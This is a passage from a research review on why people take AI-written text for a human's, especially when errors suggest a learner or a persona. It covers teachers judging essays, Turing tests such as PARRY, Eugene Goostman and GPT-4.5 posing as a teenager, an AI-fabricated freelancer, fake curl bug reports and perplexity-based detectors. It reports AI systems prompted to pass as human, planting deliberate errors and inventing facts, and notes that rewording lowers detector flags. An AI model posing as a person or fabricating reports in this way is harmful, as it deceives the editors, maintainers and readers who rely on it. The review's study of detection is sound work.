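Researchers can learn more from how people's choices vary with the text. Milička and colleagues asked participants which of two passages was easier to read before asking which one a person had written. Among those without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when they had found the human passage easier, apparently because they assumed the easier passage was the human one. Among those given feedback, the odds were only about three times as high.

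This pattern appeared without participants having to explain their choices, but the order of the questions could have encouraged it by making them think about readability first. The pattern also suggests that an awkward phrase might make people suspect a machine, contrary to what the charity reviewer assumed, but a passage can be hard to read without containing errors. To test the effect of errors directly, researchers could give some readers a clean AI report and others the same report with a few learner-like phrases added, then compare how many in each group think a person wrote it.

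## Teachers grading essays they take for learners' work

An English teacher grading learners' essays expects each writer to be a second-language learner, so if an AI wrote one of the essays, she already has a human explanation for its errors. That makes grading the closest setting to a direct test of whether people explain AI errors by imagining a human author. The test is imperfect because in nearly all of these studies the teachers knew that some essays might come from an AI, and in several the researchers had asked the AI to write badly. The results are direct evidence of who teachers think wrote an essay, but applying them to someone who checks AI reports at a charity is an inference.

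### An instructor who didn't know

*Non-Nativeness in AI-Generated Writing*, a preprint, examines how well ChatGPT can imitate a non-native writer of English. ChatGPT wrote compositions under 17 conditions, and a native-speaking English instructor assessed them without knowing that AI had written them.

The instructor suspected AI only once, in a composition set at a fairly advanced learner level, because it was so fluent. The rest passed as learners' work. The instructor noticed that their grammar was better than is usual for non-native writers, but supposed the writers had made small corrections with software such as Microsoft Word. The compositions seemed non-native mainly because of their unnatural phrasing and awkward expressions.

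The instructor imagined an author with limited English, which explained the awkward phrasing, and a grammar checker, which explained the good grammar. Each guess is sensible, since many learners use such software, but together they are hard to prove wrong. The accurate grammar was a clue that no learner had written these texts unaided, and the instructor attributed it to a human using software. With both explanations available, only a text too fluent for a learner was likely to raise suspicion. The linguist who blamed AI for a "weird" sentence in a research abstract drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence.

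There is less sign that the instructor made allowances for the flaws. On language alone, the compositions that escaped suspicion were borderline passes or slightly above average for an intermediate learner, and the instructor found their logical structure very simple and repetitive. Language teachers mark down awkward phrasing whatever its cause. The preprint concludes that it remains hard to get high marks with AI without arousing suspicion. Still, the instructor graded the compositions by the standard for the author they imagined, an intermediate learner, and had no reason to apply the higher standard for a professional writer, by which the same work would be poor.

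This was one assessor, and another might have been quicker to suspect AI. ChatGPT had also been asked to imitate learners, so the awkward phrases don't show how a teacher would interpret flaws in ordinary AI output.

### Errors as a sign of honest work

Other teachers seem to share the instructor's idea that fluency suggests AI and clumsiness suggests a learner. In *Who Wrote This Essay?*, Alexander, Savvidou and Alexander (2023) asked six lecturers who taught English as a second language in Cyprus to decide which of four academic essays, if any, an AI had written in whole or in part. The essays were at level C1, which is advanced on the European scale. The lecturers tended to attribute errors to second-language writers, and accurate grammar and sophisticated language to AI. Alexander and colleagues call this a "deficit model" because it identifies learners by what they get wrong.

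The lecturers also paid little attention to whether the facts and references were true. They knew that an AI might have written the essays, but they looked for signs of AI mainly in the language.

De Wilde (2024), in *Can novice teachers detect AI-generated texts in EFL writing?*, found that some new English teachers were quite good at spotting AI text and others struggled. The teachers used clues from both language and content. Summarising this study and the one in Cyprus, Bagni (2025), in *Writing with a Reader in Mind*, notes that teachers typically treat the absence of common learner errors as proof that AI wrote a text, and tend to credit personal or creative texts to people.

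Teachers also pass this belief on to each other. PolyU's *To delve or not to delve* (2025), a handout for language teachers, lists "fossilized errors" among the signs that a student's work is honest. These are mistakes that learners keep making long after they have met the rule, such as using a singular verb with a plural subject. The handout also lists perfect or near-perfect grammar as a sign that a student brought in an essay written beforehand.

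Judging by errors works reasonably well when students hand in a chatbot's default output, which usually has fewer errors than a learner's own work. A student can get around it by asking the chatbot to include mistakes. It is also hard on good students, whose own writing has few errors. Kurt, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*, object that it treats student writers as flawed versions of a text generator, which may help someone trying to identify machine-written text but is a poor attitude for a teacher.

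### When the AI writes badly on purpose

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, tested what happens when an AI produces weak essays. They used essays that German and Swiss secondary students had written in English for a standard test question, which asked whether it matters more that teachers relate well to students or know their subject. They gave ChatGPT the official descriptions of a weak essay (2 out of 5) and a strong one (4 out of 5) and had it write one of each. Every participant read a weak and a strong essay by students and a weak and a strong essay by ChatGPT.

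The first experiment involved 89 trainee teachers at a German university, who knew that an AI had written half of the essays. The second involved 200 mostly working teachers whose first language was English, and who knew only that an AI had written some of them. The table shows how often each group attributed an essay to a student.

| Essay | Trainee teachers | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
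| Weak, by a student | 53.7% | 83.0% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| Strong, by a student | 53.7% | 63.0% |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 50.0% | 35.5% |

The trainees were more or less guessing. The experienced teachers did better with strong essays, but they attributed almost every weak essay to a student, including the one by ChatGPT. They were also most confident when they attributed a weak essay to a student. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that these teachers may be unable to imagine a computer making simple grammar or spelling mistakes. If so, they can explain a weak essay only by assuming that a student wrote it.

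The second group may have learned from experience to associate weak writing with students. But the groups also differed in their first language and in what the researchers had told them, so experience may not be the reason. The ChatGPT figures come from only two essays, which everyone read. A weak essay is weak in structure and content as well as language, so errors may be only part of what made it look like a student's. However, the contrast between weak and strong also appears in the student essays, which a program drew at random from a large collection in the second experiment.

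For *Identifying Whether a Short Essay was written by a University Student*, Saarna (2024) asked ChatGPT to write four essays as a non-native student who makes mistakes typical of a low-level learner, other than spelling mistakes. When the results weren't bad enough, Saarna sometimes asked it to try again with more mistakes. Forty-seven people who had taught English at Japanese universities or similar institutions had about half an hour to tell these essays from four by elementary-level Japanese students. They were right 54% of the time. Only 34% recognised one of the ChatGPT essays as ChatGPT's work, and only 30% recognised another.

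Nine of the 47 teachers never attributed an essay to ChatGPT, and some participants told Saarna that they hadn't expected it to make so many human-like errors. Others complained that the instructions should have mentioned the errors were deliberate, because they would then have answered differently. They may be right, but the complaint suggests they took errors as evidence of a student author without asking whether a machine could produce them.

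Six teachers judged at least seven of the eight essays correctly, whereas guessing would have produced one or two such scores. One of them knew that ChatGPT had been told to make mistakes, and noticed that some, such as misused verbs ending in "-ing", were unusual for Japanese students. Another noticed that "I not agree" kept appearing, alongside connecting words too advanced for the level. Both checked whether the errors suited the supposed writer, as the Spanish listeners in the accent research seemed to do.

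Errors can even make a teacher suspect AI. Bagni marked 74 handwritten exam essays by Italian first-year students and became suspicious of 16. Those essays had little to do with the course, and they contained misspellings and glaring errors in the middle of fluent, polished academic English. Learners who make such errors don't usually write such fluent sentences. He suspected that the students had copied AI text carelessly or altered it as they copied.

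A later comparison gave Bagni some support. He counted the words and phrases that writers use to organise a text, express a stance or address the reader. The suspect essays used them about as often as essays by ChatGPT and DeepSeek, another chatbot, and half as often as the other students' essays. This isn't independent proof, because he had picked out the suspect essays partly for their style. But if he was right, an AI wrote the sentences and a hurried human introduced the misspellings. He explained the two features separately, whereas the charity reviewer attributed everything to one imagined author.

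### What teachers notice apart from errors

Some teachers do fairly well without relying on errors. Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023), in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays Generated*, had American high school students write short essays by hand, then corrected their spelling, punctuation and agreement errors so that these wouldn't reveal which essays were the students'. Sixty-nine high school teachers read pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and correctly identified ChatGPT's essay 70% of the time. Their confidence didn't predict their accuracy.

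Correcting the errors didn't stop teachers from associating good writing with AI. They made more mistakes when the student's essay was better, and one teacher commented, "I tended to think the better written paragraph was AI." The student essays averaged 85.5 out of 100 on pairs that participants got right and 86.7 on pairs they got wrong. That difference is small, but it is consistent with Fleckenstein and colleagues' study, where strong student essays drew more than twice as much suspicion from experienced teachers as weak ones did.

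Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Authenticity in the Era of ChatGPT*, compared 37 native English-speaking professors in Korea with 49 Korean university students who spoke English as a second language. Each participant rated five essays as human-like, AI-like or uncertain on four criteria. The professors did best on style. Excluding uncertain ratings, they correctly identified 86% of the human essays and 67% of the AI ones, while the students identified 66% and 42%. At least one professor found AI essays "too cookie-cutter and without error" to be authentic.

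The two groups also differed in how many essays they had graded, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that native speakers are better judges. Seven professors who spoke English as a second language did about as well on style as the native speakers (83% and 79%), which hints that experience with students' writing matters more than native language, though seven is too few to be sure. Shin and colleagues also expect raters would do worse if someone corrected the students' mechanical errors first, which suggests the researchers think the errors helped the raters.

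The highest accuracy comes from three teachers at Iowa State University. Kurt and colleagues gave them a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Half of the 30 texts were by students in a writing course the teachers had taught, and half were by GPT-4o, given the same assignment guidelines. The teachers were right 82% of the time, and their average confidence was 92%. They noticed that students wrote about their own experience and addressed the reader directly, while the AI tended to use abstract nouns and grand conclusions. They also remembered how students usually built up each assignment. Because they knew what kind of student took the course, they had less need to imagine one.

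These teachers gave their reasons aloud as they judged, which avoids one weakness of asking afterwards. *It's Giving AI* (Velasquez and Teston, 2026) used a similar method with some of its 76 readers, many of them writing teachers. They had to explain who or what had written short research abstracts. Some became uncomfortable when they heard themselves attributing traits and values to a human or AI author. So at least some people picture an author as they read, and saying it aloud can make them notice. The study wasn't about errors and didn't measure whether noticing made anyone more accurate.

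The table sets out accuracy, confidence and the part that errors played in the studies with figures.

| Study | Teachers | Accuracy | Confidence | Part played by errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 89 trainees | 49% | 77% | No clear pattern |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 200 experienced teachers | 55% | 80% | Weak essays passed as students' work |
| Saarna | 47 university teachers | 54% | Not measured | Some hadn't expected AI to make them |
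| Waltzer and colleagues | 69 school teachers | 70% | No guide to accuracy | Researchers had corrected the students' errors |
| Shin and colleagues | 37 native-speaking professors | 77% on style, without "uncertain" | Not measured | Their absence suggested AI |
| Kurt and colleagues | 3 course teachers | 82% | 92% | Teachers relied more on other clues |

Teachers did worst where the AI was told to write like a weak student. The models may matter too, but the most recent one in the table, GPT-4o from 2024, was not told to make mistakes. A current model could probably imitate a learner better than the ChatGPT that Fleckenstein and Saarna used. Students' own writing may also be changing. In Language on the Move's *Are language technologies counterproductive to learning?*, a university teacher complains that by 2024 machine writing had become almost impossible to tell from bad human writing,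 and blames this partly on a decline in human writing.

### Few errors, or errors excused?

Some of these results might have a simpler explanation. Perhaps teachers give AI essays good marks because the essays contain few errors, not because the teachers excuse errors by imagining a human author.

The marks fit that explanation fairly well. In *Can instructors detect AI-generated papers?* (2024), 20 experienced writing instructors graded four essays and tried to identify which ones ChatGPT had written. They were moderately confident, but only 35% got all four right. They scored the AI essays higher than the students' essays overall, especially for spelling, grammar and organisation, but lower for argument and evidence. The experienced teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' study also marked the strong ChatGPT essay about a point higher, out of seven, than strong student essays. But clean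 prose doesn't always earn better marks. In BCcampus' *Exploring Academic Integrity*, experienced raters classified 69% of writing samples correctly and gave AI-assisted and other writing similar quality scores.

Teachers' judgments don't fit the idea that AI essays pass as students' work because they lack errors. If that were the reason, the cleanest essays should pass most easily. Instead, the instructor in the preprint suspected the fluent composition, and experienced teachers attributed ChatGPT's weak essay to a student far more often than its strong one. A lack of errors also can't explain why teachers took Saarna's ChatGPT essays for learners' work, because those essays were full of errors.

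Those studies help to separate the two explanations because the AI's writing contained flaws. Fleckenstein and colleagues provide the best comparison, since they varied the quality of both the students' and the AI's essays. Waltzer and colleagues also help, by showing that teachers can still find differences once the students' errors are gone. The studies of the 20 instructors and the native-speaking professors can't separate the explanations, because errors were more common in the students' essays. The Cyprus study can't either, because it shows how lecturers reasoned but didn't vary the errors.

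Teachers can see errors as a sign of a student author without excusing them. If they do make allowances, they should mark the same flawed essay more gently when they think a student wrote it. Fleckenstein and colleagues collected both marks and judgements of authorship, and the experienced teachers' marks didn't depend significantly on who they thought the author was. Their analysis implies that teachers who attributed ChatGPT's weak essay to a student marked it about a quarter of a point lower than those who suspected AI, whereas an allowance would have raised the mark. But only 22 of the 200 suspected AI, so the study could have missed a small allowance.

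The trainees' marks were harder to interpret. If the trainees were making allowances for students, they should have given both weak essays higher marks when they thought a student had written them. They gave ChatGPT's essay about 0.6 points more in that case, but the student's essay about 0.4 points less.

On this evidence, teachers readily mistake flawed AI writing for a learner's, but they show little sign of then forgiving the flaws. They may be less forgiving than other readers because finding fault with a learner's English is part of their job. The charity reviewer, by contrast, wants to know whether the flood report is right, and she can overlook a clumsy sentence without failing at her work.

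## Conversations and submissions in which an AI was presented as a person

The teachers had to imagine the learner behind each essay. In other settings, someone had already given the AI a *persona*, a character with a name, an age and sometimes a reason for its mistakes. Tests with personas provide direct evidence of when people take a machine for a human, but less evidence of how people explain particular errors, because few judges recorded their thoughts as they went. Most judges were also trying to spot a machine, which the charity reviewer wasn't, so applying the results to her is an inference.

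### A test that rewards the right mistakes

Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Turing predicted that by 2000 the average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning (Shieber 1994, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*).

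Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the test measures ordinary human intelligence, so a machine can fail by being too good and has to make some mistakes. His main example is spelling, since nobody spells perfectly all the time. But the mistakes must be ones that ordinary people make, and machines often make other kinds. A persona can make those mistakes believable, as when a program that keeps losing track of the conversation poses as a person who would do the same.

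### PARRY

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. It searched each typed sentence for patterns it classified as hostile, friendly or neutral, adjusted its levels of fear, anger and mistrust, and chose a reply from prepared lists. It often misunderstood the question, but Wilks and Catizone note in *Human-Computer Conversation* that its stranger misunderstandings could pass for further signs of mental disturbance.

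In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) had eight psychiatrists interview the program PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. The researchers told the psychiatrists to expect hospital patients and didn't mention that one might be a program. The psychiatrists rated each reply for paranoia from 0 to 9 and recorded their reasons on tape.

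One psychiatrist asked PARRY "How do you mean?" and got the reply "Shouldn't I be?" He blamed his own wording, remarking that his question hadn't worked very well. A few lines later, he asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY answered that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist called this a non-sequitur, but this time he attributed the failure to the patient's state of mind, saying "It's possible he's become so defensive about the underworld" that he had decided not to answer directly.

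These comments record someone explaining away a machine's error as it happened, which is rare in this research. The psychiatrist named the flaw and attributed it to a human cause. This was reasonable, since the experimenters had told him he was talking to patients. He rated the non-sequitur only 2 for paranoia, though his overall rating of the patient stayed at 9.

Three other clinicians, who interviewed early versions of PARRY, diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues traced this diagnosis to the program's poor grasp of language, which led to irrelevant replies that looked like inattention, but they don't say whether the clinicians knew PARRY was a program. If the clinicians didn't know, they had noticed a real fault in comprehension and misdiagnosed it. A doctor who suspects brain damage might test the patient's memory next, and PARRY's memory was perfect, as Colby (1975) noted in *Ten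 Criticisms of PARRY*.

### Random answers that passed

Colby's group then told other experts that one of two interviews was with a computer, and asked them which one. Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists for *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...?* (1972). For *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), they sent another 200 psychiatrists interviews with a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed.

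| Program | Judges | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY | Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| PARRY | Computer scientists | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| PARRY with random replies | Psychiatrists | 69 | 34 (49%) |

All three groups did no better than guessing. The last result is the most striking, because psychiatrists rated the random version as more bizarre than the real patients and worse at understanding language. They also gave it an average of 5.94 out of 9 for thought disorder, compared with 2.99 for the patients. A judge who always picked the more disordered interviewee as the machine should have comfortably beaten chance. Either the judges ignored this clue, or about as many took it as a sign of a patient as took it as a sign of a program.

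The persona would explain that result, since people expect confused answers from a disturbed patient. Colby instead thought the test was weak because nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human". A program that gave random replies while posing as a healthy person could have shown which explanation was better. If judges had still performed at chance, the persona's illness wouldn't have been the reason.

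The judges were also reading transcripts of interviews that other people had conducted. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves. An evaluator reading a finished report has the same disadvantage as those judges, unless she can ask its author what a sentence meant.

### Whimsy and childhood

Shieber calls it "PARRY's finesse" when a designer picks a character for whom the program's failures are normal behaviour, so that no failure can count against the program. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked the idea by announcing a model of an autistic patient who never responded. He wrote that the model had the advantage of running on a typewriter with no computer attached.

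Shieber was a referee at the first Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test held in Boston in 1991, in which entrants could choose their program's topic. The winner chose "whimsical conversation", which Shieber points out is a style and not a topic. Judges could therefore read the program's nonsense as deliberate whimsy. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person, even though it garbled pronouns and repeated their sentences back to them.

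Another program played a seven-year-old. Only one of the ten judges thought it was human, although Shieber suggests that anyone would make allowances for a child of that age. Colby's program, which talked about relationship problems, persuaded two. A ready-made excuse for errors evidently isn't enough to persuade most judges, and the winner may have succeeded partly because it was more entertaining.

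The judges also made the opposite mistake. Three of them classified a human Shakespeare expert as a computer, at least one because she thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. She took a lack of errors as a sign of a machine, as many of the teachers did with essays three decades later.

### Eugene Goostman

The best-known persona of this kind is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot presented as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test, organised by Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, at the Royal Society in London. After five-minute conversations, 10 of the 30 judges took Eugene for a human. The university announced that a machine had passed the test for the first time, on the grounds that Eugene had fooled more than the 30% of judges implied by Turing's prediction.

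Vladimir Veselov, one of Eugene's makers, openly explained that a boy of thirteen can claim to know anything, but his age makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything. Critics objected that Eugene's age excused his ignorance and his nationality excused his poor English, which together lowered the standard the program had to meet.

When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked a public version of Eugene how many legs a camel has, it suggested something between two and four, perhaps three. Eugene's persona as a thirteen-year-old writing in a second language doesn't explain that answer. A judge could still have taken it for a joke, since Eugene had a cheeky manner and typed a lot of smiley faces.

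Eugene fooled 33% of the judges, but that figure doesn't explain why. Some may have excused its mistakes because it was presented as young and foreign. Others may have had a short conversation with few mistakes to excuse.

### GPT-4.5 as a 19-year-old

Modern language models don't need a persona to explain broken grammar, but one still helps them pass as human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games with students in San Diego and people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the AI half the time.

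| AI | Chosen as the human, with persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |

Both versions of each model had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona version added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. It also included instructions to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and full stops, and usually answer in fewer than five words. The character did "not have expansive world knowledge" and was not supposed to pretend otherwise.

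The persona changed the length, tone and punctuation of GPT-4.5's replies, and how much the model appeared to know. Any of these changes could have made it seem more human even if judges noticed no errors, so the gap of 37 percentage points doesn't measure how much judges excused errors. To measure that, researchers would have to put the same mistakes in the replies of a model playing a character who would make them and in those of a model without such a character.

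GPT-4.5's win rate is another reason to doubt that the persona worked mainly as an excuse. An excuse can stop a flaw from counting against a witness, but interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen similarly argue that simple tricks alone couldn't make the model seem more human than a person. If small flaws such as missing punctuation or shrugging off a hard question contributed to its success, interrogators must have counted them in its favour, perhaps as evidence that the witness was a teenager.

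### When a mistake is a good clue

Interrogators also gave a reason for each verdict. The most common, at 27%, was the witness's style of language, with comments such as "they had a typo". Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge or a mistake were among the most accurate. One interrogator chose a witness "because they made an error, which made Witness B feel more human".

Inferring a human author from an error can therefore be reasonable, in conversation as in finished texts. Models know far more than most people, so someone who doesn't know something any AI should know is probably a person. But GPT-4.5's persona included an instruction to hide its knowledge, and the clue becomes less reliable as more models do this. The accuracy figures also combine all the AIs in the study, including those without such an instruction, so they don't show whether the clue still worked against GPT-4.5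 playing a teenager.

The study also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements into questions. Interrogators chose it over a real person in 23% of games, about as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona (21%). Many chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One said "they were sarcastic", and another didn't think an AI would be so rude.

ELIZA replied unhelpfully because it couldn't understand what people typed, but these interrogators attributed its replies to a bad temper that nobody had given it. This is closer to the charity reviewer's mistake than anything the persona produced, because the interrogators came up with the human cause themselves. Only a minority did so, however, and rudeness could also make a witness seem like a machine. One interrogator decided that a human witness was too hostile to be a real person and chose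 ELIZA instead.

### Spelling in the Turing Hotel

Typos alone did little to make the chatbot Angela seem human. Whether a spelling mistake is a sound clue that the writer is human depends on how often people and models each make them. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) give some figures from group chats. They put 17 people and 19 AI agents, built on four fairly small models, into online rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Everyone then said which of the others were human.

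People made about twice as many spelling errors as the AI agents, according to a spell-checker that allowed for common slang. The difference per word must have been larger, because people averaged 5.3 words a message and the agents averaged more than three times that. A misspelling in a quick group chat is therefore reasonable evidence that the writer is a person. It does much less to rule out Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models, which made errors at close to the human rate.

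Di Maio and colleagues didn't test whether participants used spelling to decide, but their results offer weak evidence that they did. People were least accurate with Qwen2.5-14B (64%), which misspelled the most, and most accurate with gpt-oss-20b (74%), which misspelled the least, as one would expect if they took misspellings as a sign of a human. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the models differed in other ways, including how much text they produced.

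None of these rates would apply to the flood report, because people type fast in a chat and rarely correct their mistakes, while most reports have been through a spell checker.

### Editors and maintainers

Outside the laboratory, people have mistaken AI work for a person's without knowing that a test was under way. These cases are closer to the charity reviewer's situation. Most can't show whether readers explained away the flaws, because nobody recorded what the readers thought of them before learning where the text came from. Two cases have at least a partial record of those earlier reactions.

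In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets had removed articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard after doubts arose about whether she existed. One was the technology magazine Wired, which had published her article about couples who marry in online games such as Minecraft. Wired explained what had happened in *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer*.

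According to that account, the pitch looked like a good Wired story and an editor accepted it. An editor grew suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the details that the magazine's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. The editor ran the article through two AI-text detectors, and both classified it as likely human-written. The magazine concluded that the article was an AI fabrication only after examining its details more closely and corresponding further with the writer. Wired admitted that the article hadn't been properly fact-checked.

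Another editor, Jacob Furedi of the magazine Dispatch, caught Blanchard earlier. She had offered him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where people secretly trained to investigate deaths. He looked for the town and found no sign that it existed.

The editors at Wired apparently imagined the author as an ordinary freelancer, not one with poor English or too little time. The account mentions no clumsy phrasing that they had to excuse. The prose was readable, and its main flaws were invented facts that nobody had checked. The only oddity Wired says its staff noticed at the time was the trouble over payment, which made them more suspicious. So the editors mistook AI writing for a person's, but there is little sign that they did so by explaining away errors.

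The second case is a better example of the habit. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its small security team has to read every report of a possible vulnerability. In a January 2024 blog post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, he described a report claiming to have found a serious flaw in curl's code. He repeatedly questioned the sender and got one invented detail after another before closing the report later the same day.

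Stenberg also wrote that people who report bugs often aren't fluent in English, and that it can take a few exchanges to find out what they mean. Some use AI to translate or improve their phrasing, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He therefore didn't treat signs of AI in the wording as a reason to dismiss a report, and he recognised that this was partly why well-written but worthless reports took longer to reject.

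Stenberg's reasoning is sound as far as the wording goes. A person with limited English can find a real bug, and dismissing such people would be unfair to them and dangerous for curl's users. But limited English can also seem to explain a report whose content makes no sense. Stenberg limited this problem by asking about the code until the answers stopped making sense. That takes time, and by July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of the year's submissions were AI "slop". In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

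Stenberg was less mistaken than the charity reviewer, because a person did submit that report, even if an AI wrote most of it. He was also describing his general practice, and didn't say that he had attributed any particular error in the report to the sender's English.

Accounts like these are hard to use because of hindsight. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported on people who had estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had. An editor who now knows that a writer was fake may likewise remember the payment problem as an early warning and forget other oddities that she dismissed. She could also wrongly remember explaining errors away, because "I thought English was their second language" is more comfortable to say than that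 she hadn't read the piece carefully.

Stenberg's account is less vulnerable to this problem because he was defending an allowance he still intended to make, though he wrote it after losing an afternoon to a bad report. The comments on PARRY are the least vulnerable, because the psychiatrist who decided that his patient was being defensive said so into a tape recorder before anyone had told him about the program.

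## AI-text detectors and suspicion of second-language writers

Daniel Stenberg made allowances for clumsy English because some of the people who write it have found real bugs. The charity reviewer mistook an AI's text for a second-language writer's. AI-text detectors have sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 2023, researchers found that several popular detectors labelled most of a set of essays by learners of English as AI output.

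Detectors and readers respond to different features of a text, even though the two mistakes look like opposites. Audits of detectors test software, so they can't show how people explain errors. Interviews with scientists who review papers are more relevant because the scientists describe how they picture an author, though mostly an author of human-written work.

### Perplexity

Many early detectors used *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to the token that comes next. For a text of N tokens:

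perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens) ]

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, as if there were ten equally likely tokens at each step. Surprising words raise the perplexity.

Language models write by picking likely tokens, so their output tends to have low perplexity. A simple detector runs a text through a language model and labels it AI if the perplexity falls below some threshold. But someone who knows fewer English words will rely more on common ones, which are easy for a model to predict, so their writing can also have low perplexity.

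*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that a grammatical error raises perplexity because it makes the tokens of the misspelt word less probable. A learner's errors therefore make a text look more human to a detector that relies on perplexity, even though the learner's small vocabulary makes it look more like AI. "Made a strong discussion" would probably count slightly in favour of a human author.

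### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI. They gave the detectors 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old).

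On average, the detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

The researchers then had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and simplify those in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

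| Essays | False positives before | Flagged after ChatGPT changed the words |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American, vocabulary simplified | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The second row is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so a detector that flagged them was arguably right. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those far less often than the originals. Vocabulary evidently affected the results more than whether an AI had rewritten the text. In another test, the detectors flagged up to 100% of college application essays that ChatGPT had generated, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language".

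The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language, which weakens the comparison, and thirteen-year-olds' own mistakes may have raised the perplexity of the American essays. Liang and colleagues also compared more similar writers, using abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English isn't the native language wrote abstracts with lower perplexity, even when their papers had similar review scores. That supports the explanation about predictability, though the country where someone works is only a rough guide to their first language.

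Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The 61% figure is best treated as a result for seven programs in March 2023, but it is still cited more broadly. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, a 2026 opinion piece about British universities, cites it as proof of a bias "built into these tools". A systematic review about medical students, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports similar figures from six experiments, with median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on any one submission. That conclusion holds only if the student's university uses a detector like the ones in those experiments, and later audits show that detectors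 differ considerably.

### Replies from companies that check essays

One reply came from ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Its researcher Yang Jiang describes building detectors that identified ChatGPT's GRE essays with close to 100% accuracy, then comparing how they treated native and non-native writers. This work was published in 2024. Hao (2026), who took part in it, says in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that it showed carefully developed detectors aren't necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao compares banning detectors over such errors to banning cars because of accidents.

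ETS has a stake in the result, but there is a good reason its detectors might do better. GRE test-takers answer set questions under supervision, and ETS holds large numbers of genuine answers, so its researchers can measure false positives on the same kind of text they want to check. A teacher who pastes an essay on an arbitrary subject into a website has no such comparison. The ETS result shows that someone can build a fair detector for a narrow purpose, but it isn't evidence that any other product is fair.

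Many universities use Turnitin's software. According to Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, the company reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. This is plausible because a short text gives a detector less evidence, as Hao also points out. But Turnitin was describing its own product, and its detector wasn't among the seven tested in the 2023 study.

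### Larger audits

For *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, the largest test of this question, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detection systems on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Learners of English had written 10,664 of the essays. Twelve of the 16 systems gave the learners' essays higher AI scores on average than the other students' essays, but being a learner made a substantial difference in only four systems.

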